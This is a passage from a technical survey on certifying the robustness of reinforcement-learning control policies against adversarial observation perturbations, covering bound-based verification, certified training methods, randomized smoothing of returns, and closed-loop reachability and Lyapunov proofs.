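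One split, at 0, is also enough for M. To the left of 0, both ReLUs output zero and the loss is −0.6. To the right, ReLU(x) is x, so only one triangle remains and the relaxation gives −0.1. Both numbers are negative, so the action is certified. Intervals can prove the same thing, but with repeated halving they need six pieces instead of two.

| Loss on [−1, 1] | PGD from x = 0.3 | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | True maximum |
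|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L with weight 1 in place of 4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| M | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.1 |

A tester who had only the PGD and interval columns could not tell L from M, even though the action is unsafe in one case and safe in the other. In both rows, PGD finds no change of action and the intervals do not rule one out.

Halving each coordinate of an 84 × 84 image once would produce 2^7,056 boxes, so verifiers for larger inputs split on the ReLUs instead. They handle separately the case where a ReLU's input is positive, so its output equals its input, and the case where it is negative, so its output is zero. Each split removes that ReLU's triangle, and once no triangles remain, only linear problems are left and the answer is exact. But if k ReLUs can change sign within the perturbation set, there may be up to 2^k cases, or about 10^15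 for k = 50. Oikarinen and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time on every network. Good bounds help because they let the verifier discard most cases early.

### What the certification rates on Atari mean

Zhang and colleagues applied such bounds to DQN policies for four Atari games, with ε = 1/255. For each alternative action a, they computed an upper bound on

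Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

over the perturbation set, where a* is the action taken on the true observation. If no bound is positive, the action is certified. The action certification rate is the share of actions in the test episodes for which this works. Bounding the difference directly is better than bounding the two scores separately, since a perturbation that raises both by the same amount cannot change the action.

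The policies were trained with SA-DQN, the DQN version of SA-PPO. SA-DQN penalises the largest margin loss in the perturbation set. One variant estimated this maximum with PGD, and another bounded it with a relaxation. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes under a 10-step PGD attack.

| Game | PGD-trained, return | PGD-trained, certified | Relaxation-trained, return | Relaxation-trained, certified |
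|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,006 | 0.0 | 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0.0 | 44,732 | 0.475 |

On Pong, both policies get the highest possible score under PGD, so a tester who relied on PGD would have no reason to prefer either. However, the proof covers every action of one policy and none of the other's.

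The PGD-trained Pong policy's certification rate of 0.0 does not show that the policy is fragile. Training against PGD lowers the loss at the points PGD visits but does nothing to keep the bounds tight, so a robust network can still have a certification rate of zero. Relaxation-based training lowers the bound itself, which favours networks that are easy to certify as well as robust ones. The PGD-trained RoadRunner policy also has a rate of 0.0, but PGD cut its return from 34,032 to 20,402, so some of its uncertified actions do change.

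The relaxation-trained RoadRunner policy shows the same problem from the other side. It earned 44,638 without an attack and 44,678 under 50-step PGD, so the longer attack did no measurable harm. Yet more than half of its actions have no certificate. (Oikarinen and colleagues measured a rate of 0.602 for SA-DQN on this game, which is higher but leaves the same question open.)

An uncertified action can change if the true maximum of the margin loss is positive. An attack proves this by finding a positive value, while a tighter upper bound that is negative proves the action can't change. Until one of these happens, the action is undecided, and the certification rate alone doesn't show how many actions went uncertified only because the verifier's bound was too loose. A useful evaluation would divide the actions into those certified, those changed by an attack, and those still undecided.

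Even an action that can change may not matter, since two actions are sometimes equally good.

### Training policies to have tight bounds

RADIAL, the method that Oikarinen and colleagues propose, uses interval bounds during training and takes harmless changes into account. For each alternative action y, let D be the amount by which the score of the chosen action a exceeds that of y on the true observation, or zero if it doesn't. The penalty is

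D · max( 0, upper bound on Q(y) − lower bound on Q(a) + D/2 )

summed over the alternatives. If two actions have nearly equal scores, D is small and the policy pays little for letting their ranges overlap. If the scores are far apart, the ranges must stay well separated. With scores of 5 and 3, for example, D is 2 and the penalty disappears only when the gap between the ranges is at least 1.

When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the required gap from half of D to three-quarters, the BankHeist policy's return fell from about 1,350 without an attack to 896, and the RoadRunner policy's fell from about 44,500 to 4,870. The lower returns were the same at every attack budget, which suggests that the policies had almost stopped reacting to the screen. Another version of RADIAL reached a certification rate of 1.000 on Freeway but earned only 21.75, while the standard version earned 33.2 with a rate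 of 0.998. A policy that ignores its observation is the easiest to certify, so the certification rate means little without the return.

The bounds can also inform training about the future. WocaR, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced, first uses a relaxation to list the actions that an adversary might be able to cause in each state. Call this list A(s). It may include actions that no perturbation can really cause, but it leaves out none that one can. WocaR then trains a critic to satisfy

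Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The minimum makes the critic assume that the attack continues, which was the missing assumption in the critic of Robust Sarsa. If this equation held exactly, Q would be a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case return after taking action a.

Liang and colleagues argue that their estimate indicates robustness better than a learned attack, which may be too weak. But the estimate isn't a certificate, because the critic is a neural network fitted to sampled steps, and nobody has bounded its errors. For continuous actions, WocaR also searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which can miss it for the same reasons as PGD. The estimate is still a good training signal, since it followed the trend of the returns under attack on two simulated robots, though on a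 different scale.

SortRL, from Nie and colleagues, builds the bound into the network. Its policy network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that changing every input by at most ε changes every output by at most ε. Each unit adds a learned offset bⱼ to each of its inputs xⱼ, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum with fixed weights

1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

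for some ρ from 0 up to but not including 1. Adding an offset doesn't alter the distance between two inputs. Taking absolute values cannot increase the largest change in any coordinate, and neither can sorting. The weights are never negative and add up to at most 1, so the sum cannot move by more than ε either. The same holds after any number of layers, which is why the bound doesn't grow with depth as intervals do.

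In the worst case, a perturbation lowers the best score by ε and raises the runner-up by ε, so the action cannot change if ε is less than half the gap between them. With a gap of 0.01, the action cannot change for any ε below 0.005, which includes 1/255 (about 0.0039). Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and one subtraction. It can still be too conservative, because the scores may tend to move together.

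Training such a network directly by reinforcement learning is unstable, so Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary policy, then train the Lipschitz network to imitate its actions on 100,000 recorded frames. They add a loss that widens the gaps. The next table shows the percentage of actions each method certifies at 1/255.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0 | 89.49 | 59.05 | 100.0 |
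| Freeway | 100.0 | 99.82 | 99.90 | 99.94 |
| BankHeist | 97.63 | 98.17 | 96.75 | 99.69 |
| RoadRunner | 60.20 | 99.42 | 98.41 | 99.98 |

SortRL scored 33.9 on Freeway without an attack, the same as an ordinary DQN and higher than SA-DQN's 30.0, so its high rates do not come from a policy that ignores the screen. On MountainCar and LunarLander, however, it did slightly worse than the policy it had imitated.

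All four Pong policies score 21.0 under PGD at this budget, although their certification rates run from 59% to 100%. WocaR has the lowest rate but doesn't seem to be the most fragile. Liang and colleagues attacked three of the methods on Pong with PA-AD, the attack with a learned director, at the larger budget of 3/255. WocaR scored 19.7, SA-DQN 18.7 and RADIAL 13.2. So most of WocaR's uncertified actions may be ones that a perturbation can't change, or can change without lowering the score, though PA-AD, like PGD, can miss failures.

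CARRL (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses the bounds to change how the policy chooses actions. It computes the lowest score each action could have if the true state is near the observed one, then takes the action whose lowest score is highest. Suppose action A scores 7 on the observation but could score as low as 2, while action B scores 5.5 and could score no lower than 5. An ordinary DQN would take A, but CARRL would take B, because the network's score for B in the true state is guaranteed to be at least 5. An adversary may still be able to make CARRL choose a different action, but that action's score would also have a guaranteed minimum.

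CARRL's guarantee covers the network's score, which only estimates the future return. That estimate may be wrong, and ordinary training fits it to episodes without an attack. Relatedly, an action that looks safe now, such as veering on the raised path, can lead to a state where the next attack is much more damaging. For this reason, Liang and colleagues criticize methods that bound each step separately.

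### From certified actions to a certified return

If every action in an episode is certified, the return is certified as well. The adversary cannot change the first action, so it cannot change the next state, and the same argument applies to every later action. In a game with random events, this guarantee holds for the random events that occurred in that episode. Zhang and colleagues could certify the Pong score in this way for the starting conditions they tested.

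Nobody can enumerate all possible starts, but if the test episodes are a random sample of the episodes the policy will face, statistics can extend the result to all of them. All 50 test episodes were fully certified and scored 21. With 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of all episodes are not fully certified or score below 21, because if the share were larger, a sample of 50 would include at least one such episode at least 95% of the time. Even if the adversary reduced all of those episodes to the minimum score of −21, the expected score would be at least 21 − 42 × 0.058, or about 18.6. This is a probabilistic certificate on the worst-case return, and it needs no model of the game.

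The argument gets much harder once some actions lack a certificate. If an episode has n uncertified steps with m possible actions at each, the tester has to follow as many as mⁿ trajectories to find the lowest return. (Zhang and colleagues print nᵐ, which for ten steps and three actions gives 1,000 instead of 59,049.) An episode of 1,000 decisions at the BankHeist rate of 0.984 would have 16 uncertified steps. With two possible actions at each, that is 65,536 trajectories, which is feasible in a fast simulator. At the RoadRunner rate of 0.475, there would be 525 uncertified steps and about 10^158 trajectories.

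Even these counts are optimistic, because an uncertified step can take the system to states that never occurred in the test episode. The certificates for the rest of the episode then apply to states that the system may not visit. If the very first action is uncertified, we may learn almost nothing about the return from a rate of 99.9%. Oikarinen and colleagues also note that changing one early action can put the policy on an entirely different trajectory.

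They define the absolute worst-case reward as the lowest return over all sequences of actions that the bounds cannot exclude. When both the policy and the environment are deterministic, this is a lower bound on the worst-case return. Computing it takes exponential time, so they also propose the greedy worst-case reward (GWC), which follows a single path by taking, at each step, the lowest-scoring action that the bounds cannot exclude. GWC is fast, but it is not an attack, because it may take actions that no perturbation can cause. It is also not a certificate, because the worst trajectory may begin with an action that GWC does not take.

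Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with the full search on a small task, scoring the first point in Freeway within 80 frames. The two agreed in all but three episodes, where GWC was too high. This is encouraging, but 80 frames give an adversary little time to set up later harm.

GWC is not a bound, but a low value can still be informative. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD and 0 on GWC. The full search includes the path GWC followed, and rewards in this game are never negative, so the full search would also give 0. The true worst case could therefore be anywhere between the certified lower bound of 0 and the PGD upper bound of 44,300. RADIAL's GWC on the same game was 45,770, slightly above its return of 44,445 under PGD. Chance could explain the difference, but GWC is unsafe to report as a guarantee because it can exceed the return under an attack.

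Zhang and colleagues give a general bound on lost return, αT, where T is the largest shift in the action probabilities in any state. Computing it doesn't require following trajectories. With γ = 0.99 and all rewards between 0 and R_max, α is 19,802 · R_max. No return can exceed 100 · R_max, so the bound is informative only if T is below about 0.005. A DQN either keeps its action or switches completely, so T is either 0 or 1, and the bound is useless if a perturbation can change the action in even one state.

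With continuous actions, the certificate is instead an upper limit d on how far the action can move. Zhang and colleagues report that relaxation-based training made this limit a few times smaller for DDPG policies on all five robot tasks they tried. Turning the limit into a bound on return is harder. For a policy that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its action, T is about 0.4 · d/σ when d is small. T stays below 0.005 only if the perturbation moves the action by at most about 1.3% of σ in every state the system could reach. A tighter bound would need information about how the system responds to each action, which this one does not use.

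### Costs and limits

Choosing a bound means trading tightness against computation time. Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with linear bounds, which in the fastest implementation takes about three times as long as running the network. They say that tighter relaxations can be a few orders of magnitude slower. Policy networks are often small enough that the faster methods are practical at every step of training. On the same hardware, SA-DQN took 35 hours to train, WocaR took 18 and RADIAL took 17.

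Tighter bounds during training do not always produce a better policy. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL with the combined bounds instead of plain intervals, its RoadRunner return under PGD at 1/255 fell from 44,445 to 34,160. SA-DQN did better with the combined bounds, and its return on BankHeist was zero when it was trained with intervals alone.

Training with a relaxation does not always make a policy more robust to attacks than training with a gradient search. On the simulated humanoid, the SA-PPO policy trained with a relaxation had a return of 4,690 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 6,074 for the policy trained with Langevin updates, a form of gradient search. The result was reversed on a pole-balancing task, where the DDPG policy trained with a relaxation kept the full return of 1,000 and the one trained with a gradient search fell to 423.

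A certificate also covers only perturbations within its stated budget. On Pong, SA-DQN had a certificate for every tested action at 1/255, but PGD reduced its score to −19.75 at 5/255. RADIAL's certification rate at 1/255 was only 89%, yet it still scored 21.0 at 5/255.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas networks usually run in single precision, in which neighbouring numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. Rounding errors accumulate over thousands of additions, and changing the order of the additions can change the result. If the bound on the margin loss is only just below zero, the proof may not cover the network as it actually runs. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every bound in the safe direction and allowing for the deployed network's rounding errors. Verifiers can also contain mistakes, which is why the verification competitions of 2025 and 2026 included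 networks with planted failures.

The rates in this section cover only states that occurred in test episodes, and a network that is robust at all of them can still be fragile at the next state it meets. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual name "certified defense" because a training method cannot provide certificates for data that nobody has checked. For a Lipschitz policy, the check takes little enough computation to run at every step during deployment. A gap of more than 2ε between the controller's two best scores proves that the true observation would have led to the same action. If the gap is smaller, there is no proof for that step, but the controller can detect this before it acts and could switch to a cautious fallback.

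## Certifying the return with random smoothing

Proofs about single actions lose most of their value if even one action in an episode has no certificate. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by bounding the return of the whole episode, even if an adversary changes some of the actions. The controller adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. A tester runs many noisy episodes without an attack, then uses the results to compute a statistical bound on how much an adversary could lower the return.

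Kumar, Levine and Feizi developed this method for policies in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, their smoothed policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the observation and acts on the result. This still takes one run of the network per step. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it holds for networks of any size, even if their gradients are masked.

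Noise helps because the adversary no longer controls exactly what the network receives. For example, noise with σ = 0.1 would almost always move the observation away from the very narrow failures planted in SoundnessBench.

### The bound on a success rate

Suppose that an episode either succeeds or fails, and that the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it. The adversary has a total ℓ2 budget B, which means that the squares of all its changes, over all coordinates and all time steps, add up to at most B². Kumar and colleagues prove that

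P(success under attack) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from the worst possible task, in which success depends on a single noisy number. Suppose the episode succeeds exactly when the noise in one coordinate is below a threshold c. Without an attack, the probability of success is p = Φ(c/σ), so c = σΦ⁻¹(p). An adversary that uses its whole budget B on this coordinate raises it by B, which lowers the probability of success to Φ((c − B)/σ). Substituting for c gives the bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). No better bound is possible without more information about the task or the policy.

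Take a policy that wins 95% of its games with σ = 0.1.

| Total budget B | B/σ | Certified win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 9% |

More noise makes the bound fall more slowly as B grows, but it usually makes the policy play worse. If σ = 0.2 lowered the win rate to 85%, the certified rate at B = 0.2 would rise from 36% to 51%, while at B = 0.05 it would fall from 87% to 78%. The best noise level therefore depends on the budget the tester cares about.

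### Estimating p, and certifying a return

Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester has to replace it with a lower confidence limit. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy episodes per certificate and used a confidence level of 95%.

The number of episodes limits the success rate that can be certified, even for a policy that never fails. After 10,000 successes in 10,000 episodes, the 95% lower confidence bound on p is 99.97%, and the certified success rate drops below half once B exceeds about 3.4σ. If every episode succeeds, this threshold is about 1.9σ with 100 episodes and 4.5σ with a million. A fast simulator can run 10,000 episodes quickly, but a physical robot that needs a minute for each would have to run continuously for a week.

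When the return can take more than two values, the tester applies the bound to the probability of reaching each value and adds up the results. Suppose the return is 0, 100 or 200, and the noisy policy reaches at least 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.8. Its expected return is 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.8 = 179. With B = σ, the two probabilities remain at least 0.908 and 0.437, so the certified expected return is about 134.

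Estimating many probabilities from the same episodes requires a margin that covers all of them at once. With m episodes and an allowed error probability α, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of

√( ln(2/α) / 2m )

which is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes an alternative that finds a lower bound on the mean return directly, by optimisation.

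### An adversary that reacts to the noise

Smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers, and the original proof doesn't apply to control. The proof compares two distributions of noisy inputs, one centred on the true image and the other on the perturbed image. Both are Gaussian with the same shape because the adversary fixes its perturbation before the noise is drawn.

In control, the adversary can watch what the policy does at one step, infer something about the noise, and use this at the next step. Take an episode with two steps and one coordinate per step. The adversary leaves the first observation alone and shifts the second by B only if the first noise value was positive. This moves half of the noise pairs by B and leaves the other half in place. Their distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian, so the proof for classifiers doesn't apply.

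Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in three steps:

1. They replace an adversary that acts at random with a deterministic one that does at least as much harm. This is possible because one of the random adversary's possible choices must be at least as bad for the policy as its average.
2. They prove an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart. It shows that no reacting adversary can push a success probability below the worst case for a very simple adversary, which spends all of B on the first coordinate of the first observation.
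3. The simple adversary reacts to nothing, so its cloud is a shifted Gaussian again, and the formula follows.

The intuition is that the noise is fresh at every step and equally strong in every direction. Knowing the earlier noise can help the adversary decide where to push, but it doesn't reveal later noise or enlarge the budget. In a particular game, reacting may still be far better than using the whole budget at the start. In Pong, for example, an attacker would do well to wait until the ball is near the paddle. The bound already covers such cases because it is calculated for the game that is worst for the policy.

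Kumar and colleagues certified DQN policies on pole-balancing, Freeway and a single round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps. The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak, since smoothed policies are hard to attack. Both could be true. The formula for the certificate is exact for the worst-case task, but Pong is unlikely to be that task.

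When Kumar and colleagues moved from one round of Pong to a full game, the certificates did not scale with the game's length. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so it doesn't account for how much more an adversary may need to do to make the policy lose 21 points instead of one.

### A budget per step or per episode

Most of the PGD attacks described so far have a new budget for each observation. Kumar and colleagues instead give the adversary one budget for the whole episode. If an adversary can change each of H observations by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, its total budget is ε√H, because the squared distances add up. For 500 steps, the total is about 22ε.

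The two kinds of certificate can be converted, but only at a loss:

- A certificate for a total budget B covers a per-step budget of B/√H.
- A certificate for a per-step budget ε covers a total budget of ε, since the adversary might spend it all on one step.

Suppose one policy has a certificate for a total budget of 0.4 and another has one for 0.1 per step, both for 500 steps. If an adversary spreads its changes evenly, the first certificate covers only 0.018 per step, while the second covers totals as high as 2.2. Neither certificate implies the other, because the first also covers a single change of 0.4, which the second does not. To compare the policies, a tester would have to certify both against the same set of adversaries.

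### CROP: single actions and whole returns

CROP, the framework by Wu and colleagues, uses a budget per step. To certify an action, it averages each action's score over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the range of possible scores runs from 0 to 1. The action cannot change if the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most

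r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

This r is the certified radius. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, it is 0.0127. Allowing for sampling error at α = 0.05 lowers q₁ by 0.012 and raises q₂ by the same amount, which reduces the radius to 0.0096. If the averages differ by less than 0.024, there is no certificate.

On Freeway, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the RADIAL policy's radius peaked at 1.6 with σ = 1. The SA-DQN policies' radius exceeded 2 at σ = 4, with no loss of return. Noise with a standard deviation four times the full brightness range hides almost everything in any one copy of the frame. The averaged scores may depend very little on what is on the screen, which would explain the large radius. On Pong, where the policy has to follow a ball, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03. The radius rose as the ball approached the policy's paddle and fell when the ball was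 leaving or out of play, so the policy's actions were hardest to change when they mattered most.

CROP has two main ways to certify a return. One is a percentile bound for a policy that adds noise once per step. A lower bound on the p-th percentile of the return under attack is the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ )

With 500 steps, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, p′ is 13% when p is 50%. So, ignoring sampling error, if the policy earns at least 10 in 87% of noisy episodes, its median return under attack is at least 10. With 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the method can certify a median only for ε up to about 0.15σ.

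Wu and colleagues warn that their proof of this bound doesn't cover an adversary that reacts to earlier noise. A theorem by Kumar and colleagues allows for such an adversary and gives the same formula when B = ε√H.

The other way to certify the return is a slow search through every sequence of actions that an adversary might force from one starting state. The search uses the certified radii to list the possible actions at each step, and it works only if the game is deterministic. The next table gives some certified returns on Freeway over 200 steps.

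| Policy | Budget per step, ε | Noise, σ | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, relaxation-trained | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| SA-DQN, relaxation-trained | 0.001 | Large | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The PGD attack that often matched these bounds ran once from the same starting state, with the same ℓ2 budget at every step. On Pong, the search certified a return above zero only for small budgets and little noise.

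#### How confident is the search?

The confidence level in the search applies to each state separately. Wu and colleagues give the confidence in the whole certificate as 0.95^N when α = 0.05 and the adversary might attack N states. They argue that N is usually small because real attackers can perturb only a few steps. But their threat model allows a perturbation at every step, and with 200 attacked steps the confidence falls to 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

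This is a lower limit, and the true confidence may be much higher, since many actions win by far more than the sampling margin. Without a correction, though, the 95% confidence applies only to a single decision, not to the certified return. An easy correction is to divide α by the number of states, which keeps the total error probability below 5%. For 10,000 states, this only doubles the margin on each average.

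### CAMP: training for a larger radius

Kumar and colleagues trained their policies on noisy observations, which teaches a policy to cope with noise but doesn't directly enlarge the budget it can withstand. To enlarge that budget, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a training penalty for a small gap between the two highest action scores, because a larger gap gives the action a larger certified radius.

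Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning inflated the scores and made training unstable, so CAMP uses two networks. A reference network learns the task from noisy observations in the usual way. The main network learns to choose the same actions as the reference network, and only it has the penalty.

Wang and colleagues certified the resulting policies with Kumar and colleagues' method, using 10,000 episodes per certificate. They set σ between 0.2 and 1.0 for pole-balancing, between 0.4 and 2.0 for a simulated motorway, and to 12.75 or 25.5 for three Atari games with pixel values from 0 to 255. The largest gain was on pole-balancing with five frames of observation and σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains on Atari were smaller.

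The Atari budgets are also tiny compared with those in most PGD tests. A frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so changing every pixel by one brightness level produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √7,056 = 84. The table lists the budgets at which CAMP's advantage was clearest.

| Game | Total budget | Pixels that the largest budget could change by one level |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, one round | 11.25 to 63.75 | 58% of one frame |
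| BankHeist | 0 to 76.5 | 83% of one frame |
| Freeway | 38.25 to 102 | About one and a half frames |

A PGD attack with the common budget of 1/255 can change every pixel by one level in every frame. Over 250 frames, the total ℓ2 change is about 1,330 levels, or 52σ at the higher noise level. No realistic number of episodes would give a useful bound at that distance, so the smoothing certificate cannot provide the lower bound for a return measured under the usual PGD attack.

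#### The attacks beside the certificates

Wang and colleagues also attacked the policies with PGD and with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. They gave the attacks a total ℓ2 budget, as in the certificates, and averaged each result over 1,000 episodes. On the motorway task, policies trained only on noise lost much of their return at budgets of 0.4 and above, while CAMP policies trained with noise were unaffected. APGD could do more damage than PGD because its smaller steps used less of the budget at each time step.

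The policies achieved higher returns under both attacks than their certificates guaranteed. Wang and colleagues say this is because the certificate describes the worst case, and because the attacks start using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the steps that matter most. Kumar and colleagues saved the budget by attacking only when the change of action would lower the estimated return by more than a set amount.

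A third possible reason is that Wang and colleagues attacked a different policy from the one they certified. Their printed attack algorithm passes the perturbed observation to the policy without adding smoothing noise. If they ran it that way, the certified return would not be a lower bound on the return under attack, and the gap between the two would be little evidence of how loose the proof is.

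CAMP did little to protect the weakest single decision. Over 10,000 pole-balancing episodes, Wang and colleagues found that the smallest gap between the two best action scores was 0 for policies trained only with noise and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, so a certificate for that action would still guarantee almost no robustness. A bound on the whole return can still be useful when some decisions have gaps this small.

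### What the certificate covers and costs

A smoothing certificate applies only to the policy run with noise, so the guarantee no longer holds if the operator switches the noise off, even though the network is the same. The guarantee is also about the average over the starting states and random events that the test episodes sampled, except in CROP's search, which covers a single starting state.

Some developers deploy policies without the noise because it lowers performance too much. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every training method tested. The largest average certified radius among the smoothed policies was 0.207. The researchers chose to deploy the policy without noise and to report the certificate only as a check on how smooth the trained network is. This is a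 reasonable use of the certificate, but it does not cover the deployed policy.

CROP's averaged policies lose less return to noise, but each decision takes 10,000 runs of the network. Wu and colleagues measured 2 to 9 seconds per decision on graphics processors, far too slow for most robots. Using fewer runs would save time but widen the margin. CAMP needs no extra computation once deployed, but on most tasks it took about twice as long to train as a policy trained on noise alone. On Pong, for example, it took 27.9 GPU-hours instead of 12.7.

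### Continuous actions

Kumar and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on the type of action, because it uses only the noise added to the observation and the outcome of the episode. They applied it to a DDPG policy for a version of Mountain Car in which the action is a continuous acceleration and success means reaching the goal within 999 steps.

Later work has mostly kept to discrete actions. CROP's search needs a finite list of actions to try, and CAMP needs a runner-up action to measure its gap. Wang and colleagues list continuous control as future work. Smoothing certificates for the simulated robots common in PGD tests still seem rare in late 2026.

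The size of the usual budgets may be a greater obstacle than the type of action. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 11 sensor readings, and Zhang and colleagues let the adversary change each one by up to 0.075 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, this is a total ℓ2 budget of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. Even if the noisy policy succeeded in all of 10,000 episodes, certifying a success rate of one half at that budget would require σ of about 2.3. If the readings are scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, the noise would be more than twice as large as the signal, and the robot would probably fall over even without an attack.

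## Verifying the controller together with its dynamics

Randomized smoothing treats the controlled system as a black box, so its bound has to allow for the worst possible task. If equations for the system are available, a verifier can compute where each action leads, then prove that every trajectory from a region of starting states stays safe or settles at a goal.

Let f be the model of the system, so that action u in state x leads to state f(x, u). If π is the policy, one step of the closed loop is g(x) = f(x, π(x)). For example, suppose a cart at position x should come to rest at 0. The policy observes a position ŝ and sets the velocity to −ŝ. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the next position is x − 0.1ŝ. The adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.2.

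### Reachable sets

The reachable set Xₜ contains every state that the system could be in after t steps. With an adversary on the observations, each set follows from the one before:

Xₜ₊₁ = all states f(x, π(ŝ)) with x in Xₜ and ŝ in B(x)

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no adversary within the budget can make the system unsafe in that time. This approach needs one set per step, whereas the number of trajectories needed to follow every sequence of uncertified actions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

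If the cart's possible positions run from −r to r, then at the next step they run from −(0.9r + 0.02) to 0.9r + 0.02. Starting from r = 1, this range shrinks towards the interval from −0.2 to 0.2.

Exact sets are usually impractical to compute for neural networks, so tools compute larger sets that contain them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound. It bounds each coordinate of the next state, and the resulting box is the input to the following step. The boxes contain every reachable state, but the errors accumulate. Interval arithmetic, for example, does not account for the link between the cart's position and its velocity, so r grows to 1.1r + 0.02 at each step.

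| Steps | True r | r from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 141 |

Linear relaxation keeps the link and is exact for the cart, but in more dimensions, enclosing the set of states in a box at each step adds error. Suppose a two-dimensional system rotates its state by 45° and shrinks it by 10% at every step. A box that contains a square tilted by 45° must be √2 times as wide as the square, so after ten steps the box is about 11 times its original width, while the true set is about a third of its original width.

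*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early closed-loop tools often had large errors of this kind. Another approach works backwards from a set of target or unsafe states, but *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that such methods have scaled poorly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis and reports better performance, but still identifies the number of dimensions as a basic obstacle.

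### Lyapunov functions

Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function can prove something about all future steps from a condition on a single one. It gives each state x a number V(x), which is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. The decrease condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. If it holds at every state the system visits, V shrinks at least as fast as (1 − κ)ᵗ and the system converges to the goal. With κ = 0.1, at most 0.5% of the initial value is left after 50 steps. For the cart without an adversary, V(x) = |x| meets the condition with κ = 0.1.

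The condition often fails far from the goal, where a motor may be too weak to recover, so the proof also has to identify a region where it holds. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose a box D around the goal and a threshold ρ. The region S contains the states in D where V(x) is below ρ. For every state x in the box, the verifier must prove that at least one of these statements is true:

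- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside S.
- The decrease condition holds at x, and the next state g(x) is still in D.

A trajectory that starts in S can then never leave it, because every step keeps the state in the box and lowers V. The trajectory therefore converges to the goal, so S is part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system reaches the goal.

Earlier methods required V to decrease across the whole box, even at states from which the controller could not recover. When Yang and colleagues tried this on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane, PGD always found violations during training. With the new condition, they could train and verify a controller.

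Proving safety alone doesn't require proving convergence. The proof can use a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In continuous time, the α,β-CROWN tutorial requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh for some positive α. At the edge, where h is zero, this condition prevents h from decreasing, so the system stays in the safe set.

These conditions avoid a problem with one-step attacks on the return, which can miss later harm. The decrease condition concerns only one step, so a one-step search is the right way to look for violations. Like a critic, V summarises the future, but the verifier checks V at every state in the region, whereas a critic is only fitted to samples.

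### PGD inside the training loop

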